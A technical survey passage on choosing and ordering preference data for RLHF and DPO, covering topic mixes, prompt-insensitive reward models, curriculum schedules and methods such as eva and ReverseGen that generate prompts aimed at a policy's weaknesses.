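A developer with good logs may still not want to match how often each topic appears in them. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of 57,819 general prompts for reinforcement learning. Two fictional characters, Natsuki and Monika, each appeared more than 1,200 times in the set, so the team limited each character to ten prompts.

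### Dividing 1,000 labels

Suppose the developer uses the traffic shares above. Labels can follow traffic, be equal across topics, or follow the square root of traffic:

| Topic | Share of traffic | In proportion to traffic | Equal | Square root of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 49% | 490 | 200 | 350 |
| Explanations and facts | 25% | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Role-play | 16% | 160 | 200 | 200 |
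| Code | 9% | 90 | 200 | 150 |
| Medical emergencies | 1% | 10 | 200 | 50 |

The best split depends on how quickly labels reduce errors. Let q be a topic's share of traffic and n its number of labels, and suppose its error is proportional to 1/n. The average error over all traffic is then proportional to the sum of q/n. Moving labels between topics stops helping when q/n² is the same for every topic, which happens when n is proportional to √q. In the example, the square-root split gives an average error of 0.004, and the other two splits give 0.005.

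If every doubling of the labels adds the same number of accuracy points, splitting labels in proportion to traffic gives the highest accuracy on the average request. Researchers often report gains per doubling. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, added 2.4 to 4.7% to reward-model accuracy on average. At two points per doubling, switching from the traffic split to the square-root split would lower average accuracy by 0.2 points and raise accuracy on emergencies by 4.6 points. Switching to the equal split would lower average accuracy by 1.0 point and raise accuracy on emergencies by 8.6 points. The square-root split is a reasonable default if the developer doesn't know which assumption holds, because it lowers average accuracy only slightly.

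Both calculations assume that labels on a topic improve performance on that topic and don't affect performance on others. Published experiments contradict both assumptions.

### Mixes in published recipes

For Llama 3, annotators largely determined the topics, because Meta asked them to hold conversations with its models and compare responses at every turn (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 human-labeled samples. Its general and science prompts come from WildChat, sampled by topic and complexity, and its code and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. Olmo 3's instruction-following model was trained with DPO on 259,922 prompts, mostly from its own fine-tuning data, and no human judged the responses.

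| | Llama 3 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests and chat | 82% | 46% | 28% |
| Code | 7% | 22% | 16% |
| Maths, science and reasoning | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| Multilingual | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Safety | Not listed | Removed | 10% |
| Other or mixed | – | – | 19% |

The categories don't match exactly. Llama 3's reasoning category includes tool use, for example, and Olmo 3's chat category includes prompts with precise formatting constraints. Even so, the mixes differ too much for there to be a standard one.

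*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe from the Allen Institute, organises its prompts by source. Its mix for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 preference pairs. About 49% reuse prompts from fine-tuning, and about 35% come from sets built to teach the model to follow explicit constraints.

Several teams found that adding prompts on a topic doesn't reliably improve performance on it. The Tulu 3 team generated prompts from the viewpoints of invented people. The prompts with explicit constraints improved the model's score on a constraint-following test, but the maths and code prompts didn't improve maths and code scores. The Olmo 3 team started from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, with WildChat capped at 35%, then replaced half of it with prompts from a single domain. Extra code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks.

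The same thing happened with human labels. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, a reward model trained only on the code part of HelpSteer3-Preference got 54.8% of the coding questions right. One trained on everything except code got 71.4%, the same as one trained on all the data. JudgeBench has only 42 coding questions, so the difference is seven answers, but the code-only model also did worse on the code section of a second benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% against 68.4%).

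The teams' explanations concern the responses and labels, not the prompts. The Olmo 3 team says a prompt's domain doesn't predict how much the chosen and rejected responses will differ. Wang and colleagues point out that their annotators considered comments and coding style, while the benchmarks test only correctness. A quota for code prompts is therefore of little use if the model can't learn what the developer wants from the labeled pairs.

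The prompt mix that produces the best score on a reward-model benchmark may not be the best one for reinforcement learning. On RM-Bench, a reward model trained only on the multilingual data scored 82.4%, against 79.9% for one trained on the English data, mainly because longer responses misled it less. But when the two models served as the reward for reinforcement learning, the English one raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Arena-Hard's judge may favour longer answers, which would exaggerate the gap. The annotators for the two datasets also came from different companies, so the prompts were not the only difference.

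Other comparisons of mixes show small or unstable effects. The Tulu 3 team's mixes for the 8-billion-parameter model averaged between 60.5 and 62.3. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the better of two mixes depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. An early mix scored higher at the higher rate (72.7 to 71.1), while the final mix scored higher at the lower rate (74.4 to 71.2). The Olmo 3 team found that nine hand-made mixes beat random sampling. Some of the best mix's lead is probably luck, since the team chose it by its results.

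The best evidence for using many different prompts comes from Tulu 3. Its team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more of the existing responses to each prompt, but average performance barely changed. Adding pairs with new prompts did improve performance. For a developer with a fixed budget, this favours labelling one pair for each of many prompts over several pairs for each of a few.

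The composition of a preference dataset can matter more than its size. In Shen and colleagues' comparison of four datasets, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of the number of examples. They also report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combined five DPO datasets into a mix that is 30% smaller than Tulu 3's and gave better results across 14 benchmarks. However, the selection also used prompt quality and reward scores, so the gain can't be credited to coverage alone.

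### Reward models that ignore the prompt

Hu and colleagues draw prompts from varied categories so that the reward model won't be accurate in one domain and weak in another. A reward model can be weak in some domains because it has learned to judge responses without considering the prompt. In most datasets, each pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so the model can reduce its training loss by learning which responses look better in general. If labelers usually prefer longer responses, the model may score a long answer higher even when the user asked for one word.

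Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, replaced the prompts in a reward model's training data with other prompts from the same dataset. The reward differences between the chosen and rejected responses stayed close to their original values on average, even though the new prompts were unrelated to the responses.

They split the reward difference for a pair, Δr, into a prompt-free part that depends only on the two responses and a prompt-related part:

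Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr_related(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr_free(y₁, y₂)

The prompt-free part is the value that makes the prompt-related part neutral on average:

average over prompts x of σ( Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr_free(y₁, y₂) ) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two responses. Raising Δr_free always lowers the average, so we can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. If three equally weighted prompts give differences of 3, 2 and 1, then Δr_free is 2 and the prompt-related parts are 1, 0 and −1.

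During training, the method updates the reward model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free difference and returns the others to the pool for later. A large prompt-free difference means the reward model already scores the chosen response higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen this bias.

This raised the average RewardBench score of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for RRM, an earlier method for the same problem. When the reward model was used to pick the best and worst responses for DPO, the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 40.6%, compared with 30.5% for standard training and 39.5% for RRM. The advantage over RRM is small on policy performance, which matters most. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may not be a simple sum of two parts.

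Broader prompts alone may not solve the problem. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues copied preference pairs, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and swapped the labels to match. A model has to read the prompt to get both versions right. But standard training on this data lowered a small reward model's RewardBench score from 52.0 to 46.4, because the model learned a simple length preference. Training with their own method gave a score of 51.6.

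A developer can run the prompt-swapping test on an existing reward model without buying labels. If swapping prompts hardly changes the reward differences, adding topics may be less useful than adding prompts that reverse which response is better and using a training method that makes the model take the prompt into account.

### Sharing the budget among users

Quotas for topics don't help when people disagree about the best response to the same prompt. Ding and colleagues' method, described earlier, decides whose labels to buy and fills in the rest with an AI model's guesses. It measures how well the data represents each person by a utility U, which is one minus the average squared error of that person's labels. The value of buying a label is roughly proportional to

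expected error removed × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here w is the person's weight, which the developer can raise for a priority group. The parameter ρ controls how strongly the method favours people the data represents poorly. At ρ = 1 it doesn't favour them. At ρ = −5, a person with a utility of 0.75 counts about twice as much as one with 0.90, which would roughly cancel the effect of doubling w for the second person.

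Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a tenth of their simulated people. At ρ = 1, that group received over a third of the labels and its utility rose by 9 to 10 points, while the average over everyone fell. Compared with equal weights at ρ = 1, using the doubled weight with ρ = −5 raised the group's utility by about 4 points and lowered the average by at most 0.2.

These priorities had almost no effect on the trained policy. On the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied them, each measure of how well the policy predicted preferences changed by at most 0.13 points. Buying labels where the AI model's guesses were likely to be wrong mattered more, with gains of at least 0.37 points over random choice. But the priority group was a random tenth of the population, so its range of preferences was probably much like everyone else's. A group with distinctive preferences, such as speakers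 of a less common language, might depend more on its own labels.

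## Ordering prompts and pairs from easy to hard

A curriculum changes only the order in which the policy trains on the data, usually from easy to hard, whereas selection changes the data itself. The hope is that the policy will learn more from subtle cases after training on clear ones. Some DPO curricula have large reported gains, but they usually change more than the order. The trials that came closest to changing order alone showed little or no benefit.

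### Kinds of schedule

A fixed schedule sorts the data by difficulty once and trains on it in that order. A staged schedule divides the sorted data into buckets and trains on one bucket at a time. A self-adjusting schedule remeasures difficulty as the policy changes, for example by tracking success rates on maths problems.

Competence-based schedules let the pool of available examples grow during training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, take theirs from earlier work on machine translation. At step t of T, each batch comes from the easiest share c(t) of the data, where

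c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀² )

and c₀ is the share available at the start. If c₀ is close to zero, half the data is available after a quarter of the training and 90% after 81% of it. Despite the name, nobody measures the policy's competence, because the formula fixes the schedule in advance.

This schedule also changes how often the policy trains on each example. Easy examples stay in the pool throughout, while the hardest ones enter just before the end. If c₀ is close to zero and every batch is a random draw from the pool, an example at rank d (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest) gets 2(1 − d) times its normal share of training. The easiest examples get double their share and the hardest tenth gets about a tenth of its share, so a competence-based schedule is partly a way of dropping hard examples.

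The developer also has to decide whether to sort prompts or pairs. The two orders can differ a lot, as they did for prompt C. Most published curricula for preference training sort pairs, so they provide only indirect evidence about ordering prompts.

### Curri-DPO and the moving reference

Pattnaik and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO in 2024 to make models more helpful in general. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a judge ranks four responses to each prompt from R₁ (best) to R₄ (worst). Each prompt supplies three pairs, and R₁ is the chosen response in all of them. The policy trains first on every prompt's R₁–R₄ pair, then on the R₁–R₃ pairs, then on the R₁–R₂ pairs. Between stages, the newly trained policy becomes the reference policy.

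For the invented pool, leaving out the middle one of each prompt's five samples gives these reward gaps:

| | Prompt | Stage 1, "easy" | Stage 2, "medium" | Stage 3, "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Are you an AI?" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | Mortgage explanation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | "Fix it please", nothing attached | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| D | Olympiad proof | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| E | Friend's overdose | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

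Curri-DPO ranks pairs only within a prompt, so C's "hard" pair has five times the gap of A's "easy" pair. Kumar and colleagues make the same criticism and add that Curri-DPO can only shuffle the pairs within each stage. Every prompt also appears in every stage, so the method does not order prompts.

Replacing the reference policy matters more than it may seem. DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β). If the next stage uses that policy as its reference and learns the same rewards, it multiplies by the same factor again. After K stages the result is

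π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( K · r(x, y) / β )

which is the policy that a single stage would produce with β/K instead of β. Three stages can therefore move the policy as far as one run with a third of the penalty for drifting.

The rewards of B's best and worst responses differ by 2, so the judge prefers the best one 88% of the time. After three complete stages, the implicit reward difference measured against the original policy would be 6, or a preference of 99.8%. Real stages use different pairs and stop well before the ideal policy, so the effect is smaller in practice. Even so, a fair comparison with ordinary DPO should at least include a version with a lower β.

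### A staged curriculum for safety

Kumar and colleagues' own method, Staged-Competence, combines Curri-DPO's reference updates with a competence-based schedule inside each stage. To rank pairs across the whole dataset, they have the untrained model answer each prompt once, then use an embedding model to compare that answer, ŷ, with the two labelled responses:

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. A pair is easy if the model's own answer is closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. The measure takes little compute but, like Selective DPO's validation loss, it works only on pairs that already have labels.

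Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that no longer had their built-in refusals. They took pairs from SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and kept only those in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. This should have removed many wrong labels.

On three safety benchmarks unlike the training data, models trained with Staged-Competence gave harmful responses 13.6 percentage points less often than models trained with standard DPO. Five kinds of jailbreak attack also succeeded 16.5 points less often against the Staged-Competence models. Both figures are averages over three training runs of each of the three models. Staged-Competence matched standard DPO's safety using 75% of the data.

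These are large gains, and extra training doesn't explain them. Each of the three stages makes five passes over a third of the data, which takes as many steps as five passes over all of it. (Yi had slightly fewer steps, because five passes per stage made its answers worse.)

The reference updates could explain much of the gain, though. The difference in log-probability between safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times its size under standard DPO, and by the calculation above, the updates alone could make it up to three times as large. The difference also jumped at the start of each stage, when the reference changed. Both methods used a β of 0.1, so the main comparison combines the effects of order, seeing hard pairs less often, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

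### Sorting by prompt and pair together

A two-dimensional curriculum sorts response pairs by prompt complexity and by how easily a judge can distinguish the two responses. Three levels on each axis give a grid of nine cells. Training starts with simple prompts whose responses clearly differ and ends with complex prompts whose responses are nearly equal. In the invented pool, B would come early and D last.

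The grid doesn't determine whether a simple prompt with a close pair, such as A, comes before or after a complex prompt with a clear pair. The developer can finish all the simple prompts first, finish all the clear pairs first, or move diagonally across the grid. Nine cells allow 42 orders, even if each cell must come after every cell that is easier on one axis and no harder on the other. A developer who tries several orders and keeps the best will probably overestimate that order's advantage.

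The argument for starting with clear pairs is that their gradients vary less. At the first step of DPO, the average gradient from a label is proportional to p* − ½, where p* is the chance that the judge prefers the better response, and the standard deviation is proportional to √(p*(1 − p*)). The two expressions equal 0.38 and 0.32 for B's best and worst responses, and 0.05 and 0.50 for A's. Pairs like A's need about 100 labels before the average gradient is as large as its standard error, while pairs like B's need only one.

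Label noise is a good reason to buy fewer labels on close pairs, but a weak reason to train on them last. Later training can average out noise from early steps, but noise from the final steps stays in the finished model, so noise alone would be a reason to train on close pairs first. This argument doesn't apply when a reward model supplies the labels, because its errors are consistent and don't average out in any order.

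### A different loss for the closest pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, use a different training loss for the hard pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback's pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, largest first, and trains on them with DPO. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, whose difference is below a threshold τ of 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

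The switch is meant to avoid likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can improve even when both fall. For example, if the chosen response's reward falls to −5 and the rejected one's to −8, the loss is the same as if they had moved to +3 and 0. Pang and colleagues argue that displacement happens more often when the responses are similar. Supervised fine-tuning can only make the chosen response more likely.

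They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so these scores aren't comparable with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores from other papers:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 3.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.9 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
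| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Pang and colleagues' abstract describes a consistent improvement across three benchmarks, but Llama's Arena-Hard score was 3.8 points lower than with DPO.

The best-controlled part of the study compares three runs that start with the same DPO training on the sorted easy pairs. One run then continues with DPO on the hard pairs, one stops, and one switches to supervised fine-tuning. The run that switched had the highest length-controlled win rate. This supports treating hard pairs differently from easy ones, but it doesn't test the order of the data, which is the same in all three runs.

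The gain is sensitive to τ. Raising τ to 1 moved 18,653 pairs into the final stage and lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.4 to 6.5. With τ at 1.5 and 30,653 pairs, the score was 3.8, almost exactly the model's starting score. A long final stage of supervised fine-tuning seems to undo the preference training before it.

In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, to imitate errors in the ratings. The score fell to 8.7, below ordinary DPO's, so the swap removed the whole gain. They still present this as a sign of robustness because the result is close to the baselines. Ranking pairs by a reward model's scores or by the distance between embeddings also gave length-controlled scores below DPO's, though those runs used a tenth of the learning rate.

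### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A curriculum for reward models avoids that complication because a reward model has no reference policy to replace. If the model is linear with fixed features and training runs until the loss stops falling, order makes no difference, because the loss has a single minimum. Order can matter when training stops sooner or changes the features.

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) train reward models on AI-made labels, moving from easy pairs to hard ones. They attribute poor generalisation to noisy labels, a mismatch between training data and later use, and pairs too hard for the model. They treat all three as matters of difficulty, so they build pairs at several levels of difficulty for the curriculum. The resulting reward models generalised better than those from existing methods without a curriculum, and policies trained with them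 improved significantly. Because the method also constructs its own pairs, this comparison measures the combined effect of the new data and the new order.

ByteDance's team, whose Pre-PPO method adds low-reward prompts, also prioritised maths and code prompts early in reinforcement learning, ordering prompts by task instead of difficulty. This may help because maths and code answers are easier to check, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit a faulty reward at the start.

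### Trials of order with little else changed

Gao and colleagues came close to separating order from selection while developing Selective DPO. For each of four models and two datasets, they compared three kinds of run:

- all the pairs in random order
- all the pairs from easiest to hardest, ranked by validation loss
- only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs, in random order

Gao and colleagues measured win rates throughout training, using ArmoRM as the judge and three random seeds. The sorted runs did well while training on easy pairs, then got worse as the hard pairs arrived. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, and Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from leaving out hard examples. Selective DPO still sorts the pairs it keeps, although this result suggests that it could shuffle them.

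They also tested two explanations for the late decline, using Mistral 7B. One was that the policy might forget what it had learned earlier when the data changes from easy to hard, but mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't help. The other was the learning rate, but raising or lowering it neither prevented nor delayed the decline. In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in an order based on a 3-billion-parameter model's losses. It did slightly worse than with an order based on its own losses, so using a smaller model's ranking saves compute but slightly reduces quality.

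Xiao and colleagues tested an order of prompts, which is more relevant to prompt choice. They trained Tulu on all of UltraFeedback's prompts, starting with those that had the highest mean reward and gradually adding harder ones. The length-controlled win rate was 33.8%, compared with 34.4% in random order, and the raw win rate was 34.8%, compared with 36.5%. These small losses could be due to chance, since they come from one run of one model. But training on only the easiest 30% of prompts had given 38.9%, so leaving out hard prompts worked much better than putting them last.

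Earlier results are mixed too. In their review, Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kim and Lee found no clear benefit from sorting preference data by prompt length or by a score based on the model's attention. Gao and colleagues count Curri-DPO as a positive result, but note that it also used several pairs per prompt and an updated reference model.

### Changes that come along with order

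A decaying learning rate can turn a curriculum into a filter. Many training runs lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, from its peak at the start to nearly zero at the end. Pang and colleagues do this by default. With an optimiser such as AdamW, the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the policy. If one cosine schedule covers the whole run, the training steps divide up the total learning rate like this:

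| Part of the run | Share of the data | Share of the total learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 50% | 82% |
| Last quarter | 25% | 2.5% |
| Last tenth | 10% | 0.2% |

An easy-to-hard order then nearly removes the hardest quarter of the data. Dropping hard pairs often improves DPO, so the order would appear to help. Reversing the order would nearly remove the easy pairs instead. A warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training, reduces the influence of the earliest examples. Xiao and colleagues used one for the first 10% of steps, so their easiest prompts had less influence than their place in the order suggests.

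Extra data is another confound. Curri-DPO trains on three pairs per prompt, so one pass takes three times as many steps as one pass of DPO on one pair per prompt. A fair baseline would train on the same three pairs in random order. Restarting the learning-rate schedule at every stage also strengthens training, even when the number of steps is the same.

To isolate order, a developer can hold the prompts, responses, labels and number of passes fixed, keep the learning rate constant after a short warm-up on separate data, and compare six runs:

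| Order of the data | Reference policy never changes | Reference policy changes twice |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Run 1 | Run 4 |
| Easy to hard | Run 2 | Run 5 |
| Hard to easy | Run 3 | Run 6 |

The reference should change at the same steps in runs 4, 5 and 6. The difference between runs 1 and 4 then gives the effect of changing the reference, and the differences within each column give the effect of order. The hard-to-easy runs matter because grouping similar examples could help whether the easy or the hard ones come first. If runs 2 and 3 both beat run 1, the benefit comes from the grouping, not from starting with easy examples.

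One run of each may not be enough to detect a one-point effect. Xiao and colleagues' three Tulu runs on easier prompts had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. At that level, detecting the effect at two standard errors takes about 15 runs of each kind. Their Mistral runs varied by only 0.3 points, in which case one run of each would be enough. Both figures include the effect of drawing different prompts for each run, so they may overstate the variation between runs on identical data.

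### The order of buying labels

The DPO experiments described here reorder existing responses, so they don't reduce labeling costs. A developer who buys labels in rounds can also choose which prompts to label first, and that order affects the responses. If the policy fails prompt D every time, a label bought now compares two failed proofs. If the policy succeeds one time in five after two rounds of training on other prompts, five new samples have a 67% chance of including a correct proof, which can be compared with a wrong one for the same price. Sorting a fixed dataset can't provide this benefit, because D's original five proofs are wrong no matter when the policy trains on them.

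## Writing new prompts aimed at the policy's weaknesses

Instead of waiting until the policy can sometimes solve prompt D, a developer can write new prompts that the policy answers well on some attempts and badly on others. Self-RIP, described earlier, imitates good prompts without looking for the policy's weaknesses. Other methods look for those weaknesses first and then write prompts that target them.

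### Room for improvement

A low score is the obvious sign of a weakness, but it doesn't show that the policy could do better. If a prompt makes contradictory demands, every possible answer might score −3, and training on it would achieve nothing. A better measure is regret, the difference between the average reward of the best possible policy, π*, and the average reward of the current policy, π:

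regret(x) = E_π*[ r(x, y) ] − E_π[ r(x, y) ]

The contradictory prompt has zero regret. The current policy averages 2 on prompt B, the mortgage question, so if the best possible policy would average 3.5, B's regret is 1.5. Prompt D, the olympiad proof, does have a correct answer, and if that answer would score 3, D's regret is about 6.

Nobody knows what the best possible policy would write, so developers have to estimate regret. In eva, Ye and colleagues estimate it from the policy's own samples, usually as the reward gap. This gap is 2 for B but only 0.1 for D, because the policy has never written a correct proof. The estimate is therefore narrower than regret, since it measures roughly how much the policy would gain if it always answered as well as it sometimes does. It may be more useful than regret for DPO on the policy's own responses, because five failed proofs include no good response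 to imitate.

The two measures of weakness lead to different choices. Ranking prompts from lowest mean reward to highest puts D first. Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward gaps selects D about 1% of the time and B 24% of the time. Most of the remaining draws go to C, the prompt with the missing attachment.

### How eva works

Ye and colleagues describe training as a game between two players. The solver is the policy, which tries to answer well. The creator supplies the prompts and is rewarded according to the solver's regret on them. In the ideal version, the creator finds the prompts with the most regret, and the solver trains to minimize that worst-case regret. Rewarding the creator for regret rather than for low solver rewards keeps it from winning with prompts that nobody can answer, because those prompts have no regret.

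The real creator is a fixed procedure in which a language model rewrites prompts according to written instructions, and it is not trained to find better prompts. The worst-case guarantee therefore applies to the ideal game, not to eva itself.

In the main experiments, the policy was Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM was the reward model, and the policy had already gone through one round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The next round had five steps:

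1. Estimate the regret of each prompt as the reward gap among six sampled responses.
2. Draw a quarter of the prompts, with chances proportional to their gaps.
3. Rewrite each of these prompts four times in succession. Some rewrites add a constraint, a detail or a reasoning step, and others produce a new prompt on a related subject.
4. Build a new training set of the same size, with 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.
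5. Sample six responses to each prompt in the new set, let the reward model pick the best and worst, and continue DPO on those pairs.

The gaps go out of date while the policy trains on a whole set, so an online version of eva updates the prompts after every batch of eight. It takes the four prompts in the batch with the highest estimated regret, writes four new versions of each, and stores them in a buffer that holds 3,200 prompts. Once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer and half from the original prompts. New prompts replace the oldest ones and those the policy has already trained on. When the original prompts run out, training continues on the buffer alone.

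### Eva against more human prompts

With DPO, eva raised the Arena-Hard score of Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, from 51.6 to 60.1. The online version, which used the reinforcement-learning algorithm RLOO, reached 62.4, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at the time. Newer models have since passed these scores, so the comparisons between prompt sets are now more informative than the scores.

The most useful comparison is with a second round of ordinary training on 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, which Ye and colleagues call human prompts because people wrote most of them. These are the Arena-Hard scores for four training methods:

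| Training method | After the first round | Second round with eva | Second round with new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

With DPO, new human prompts produced nearly the same gain as Eva. Eva's lead was larger with SimPO and ORPO, and averaged 2.7 points across the four methods. A single round of DPO on 60,000 original prompts also reached 58.9. Eva is therefore most valuable to developers who have run out of fresh prompts, because those with a large unused pool can get most of the benefit by using more of it.

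The online results also support this. With 10,000 prompts in total, eva scored 57.3 and ordinary RLOO scored 52.6. Eva scored 62.4 after training on 30,000 prompts, all derived from the same original 10,000, while RLOO scored 62.7 after training on 60,000 human prompts.

Eva helped much less on AlpacaEval 2. With DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate only from 55.0 to 55.4, while new human prompts raised it to 55.7. Eva raised the raw win rate by 3.9 points. It also made responses 13% longer, so length probably explains part of its Arena-Hard gain, which isn't corrected for length in these experiments. Length doesn't explain the comparison with human prompts, because those also made responses 10% longer.

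Some of the comparisons are unstable. A second round of new human prompts raised the Arena-Hard score by 8.2 points when each round had 10,000 prompts, but lowered it from 53.2 to 47.0 when each had 20,000. Ye and colleagues suggest that models lose some of their ability to learn as training continues, but this doesn't explain why the smaller sets worked so well.

### Which prompts to rewrite

Ye and colleagues also varied the rule for choosing which prompts to rewrite. Every run started from the same DPO model:

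| Prompts used in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Largest gap, not rewritten | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| Random, rewritten | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| High reward variance, rewritten | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| High mean reward, rewritten | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Low mean reward, rewritten | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Small gap, rewritten | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| Best response far above the mean, rewritten | 60.0 | 56.0 |
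| Large gap, rewritten | 60.1 | 55.4 |

Rewriting prompts with low mean rewards worked less well than rewriting random ones, which supports defining weakness by regret rather than by low mean reward. Rewriting prompts with small gaps worked worst. In the five-prompt pool, favoring small gaps would mean choosing D or E almost 80% of the time, and making D harder is unlikely to help a policy that already fails it every time.

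Rewriting prompts chosen by gap scored 2.6 points higher than rewriting prompts chosen at random, which scored 5.9 points higher than having no second round. Much of the 5.9-point gain may come from the prompts being new, since the runs without rewriting reused first-round prompts, and new human prompts reached 59.8 without selection or rewriting.

The poor result for variance is puzzling. Variance and the reward gap both measure spread. With six responses, the standard deviation must be between 29% and 50% of the gap, so variance and the gap should rank most prompts similarly. But Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between them.

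One difference is that variance grows with the square of the gap, so drawing in proportion to variance favours extreme prompts more strongly than drawing in proportion to the gap. C's share of the draws in the five-prompt pool would rise from 71% to 90%. But a version of eva that simply took the prompts with the largest gaps scored 59.5, so a preference for extreme prompts can't fully explain why variance scored only 54.8. These scores come from single training runs, so chance may account for much of the difference.

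The instructions for rewriting matter about as much as the selection rule. With the same rule, Arena-Hard scores ranged from 57.2 for instructions to write varied new prompts to 60.6 for instructions to write more complex ones. The score also rose from 60.1 to 61.9 when the policy revised its best response to each prompt before training.

### Training a model to find failures

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReverseGen, which trains a prompt writer that, unlike Eva's creator, learns from its results. ReverseGen first teaches this language model, the proposer, to write prompts similar to a set of examples. The target model answers the proposer's prompts, and an automatic check marks each answer as a success or a failure. ReverseGen then trains the proposer with DPO on pairs of prompts, in which the chosen prompt made the target fail and the rejected one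 did not. After several rounds, the target trains on the new prompts by supervised fine-tuning.

The preference labels here are about prompts and train only the proposer. GPT-4o-mini writes the answers for the maths and knowledge questions, so the target model partly learns from a stronger model.

In one test, Li and colleagues tried to make the target's confidence match its accuracy on exam questions. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. With 2,448 training questions, the target scored 0.703 using ReverseGen's questions and 0.701 using human-written ones. More questions helped, as the score rose to 0.763 with 10,000 from ReverseGen. Seeking failures also helped, since the target scored 0.729 with questions from a proposer that had not learned to do so.

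Training on failure-seeking prompts didn't clearly help with maths. The target scored 80.9% on GSM8K after this training and 81.4% after training on prompts from a proposer that had learned only to imitate the example questions. On GSM-Plus, a version of GSM8K with altered questions, the scores were 59.3% and 59.0% respectively.

A proposer rewarded for any failure can earn that reward with faulty questions as well as hard ones, which makes this setup close to the game that Ye and colleagues reject. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to remove invalid questions, but some appear to get through. One of their examples of a question that makes the target uncertain gives two cubic polynomials, f and g, and asks for f(g(x)). The correct answer has degree nine, but the four polynomials offered as answers are all cubics, so only the extra option "None" is right.

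### New problems from repeated errors

When answers can be checked, a developer can track the policy's success rate on each problem and see which ones it isn't learning. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model on maths problems for a while and count a problem as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reached 50% in any pass through the data and trended downward. Taken literally, this excludes problems the model fails every time, because their trend is flat, but Liang and colleagues say they mean to include them.

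The method then writes new problems in four steps:

1. A larger model lists the concepts behind each failed problem, such as the properties of equilateral triangles, and combines concepts from the same branch of maths into new problems.
2. Each branch gets a share of the new problems in proportion to its failure rate. If the rates are 30% for geometry, 15% for precalculus and 5% for algebra, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.
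3. A strong reasoning model answers each new problem several times. The problem stays only if at least half of the answers agree.
4. The policy attempts the remaining problems, and those it solves about 25% to 75% of the time become training data.

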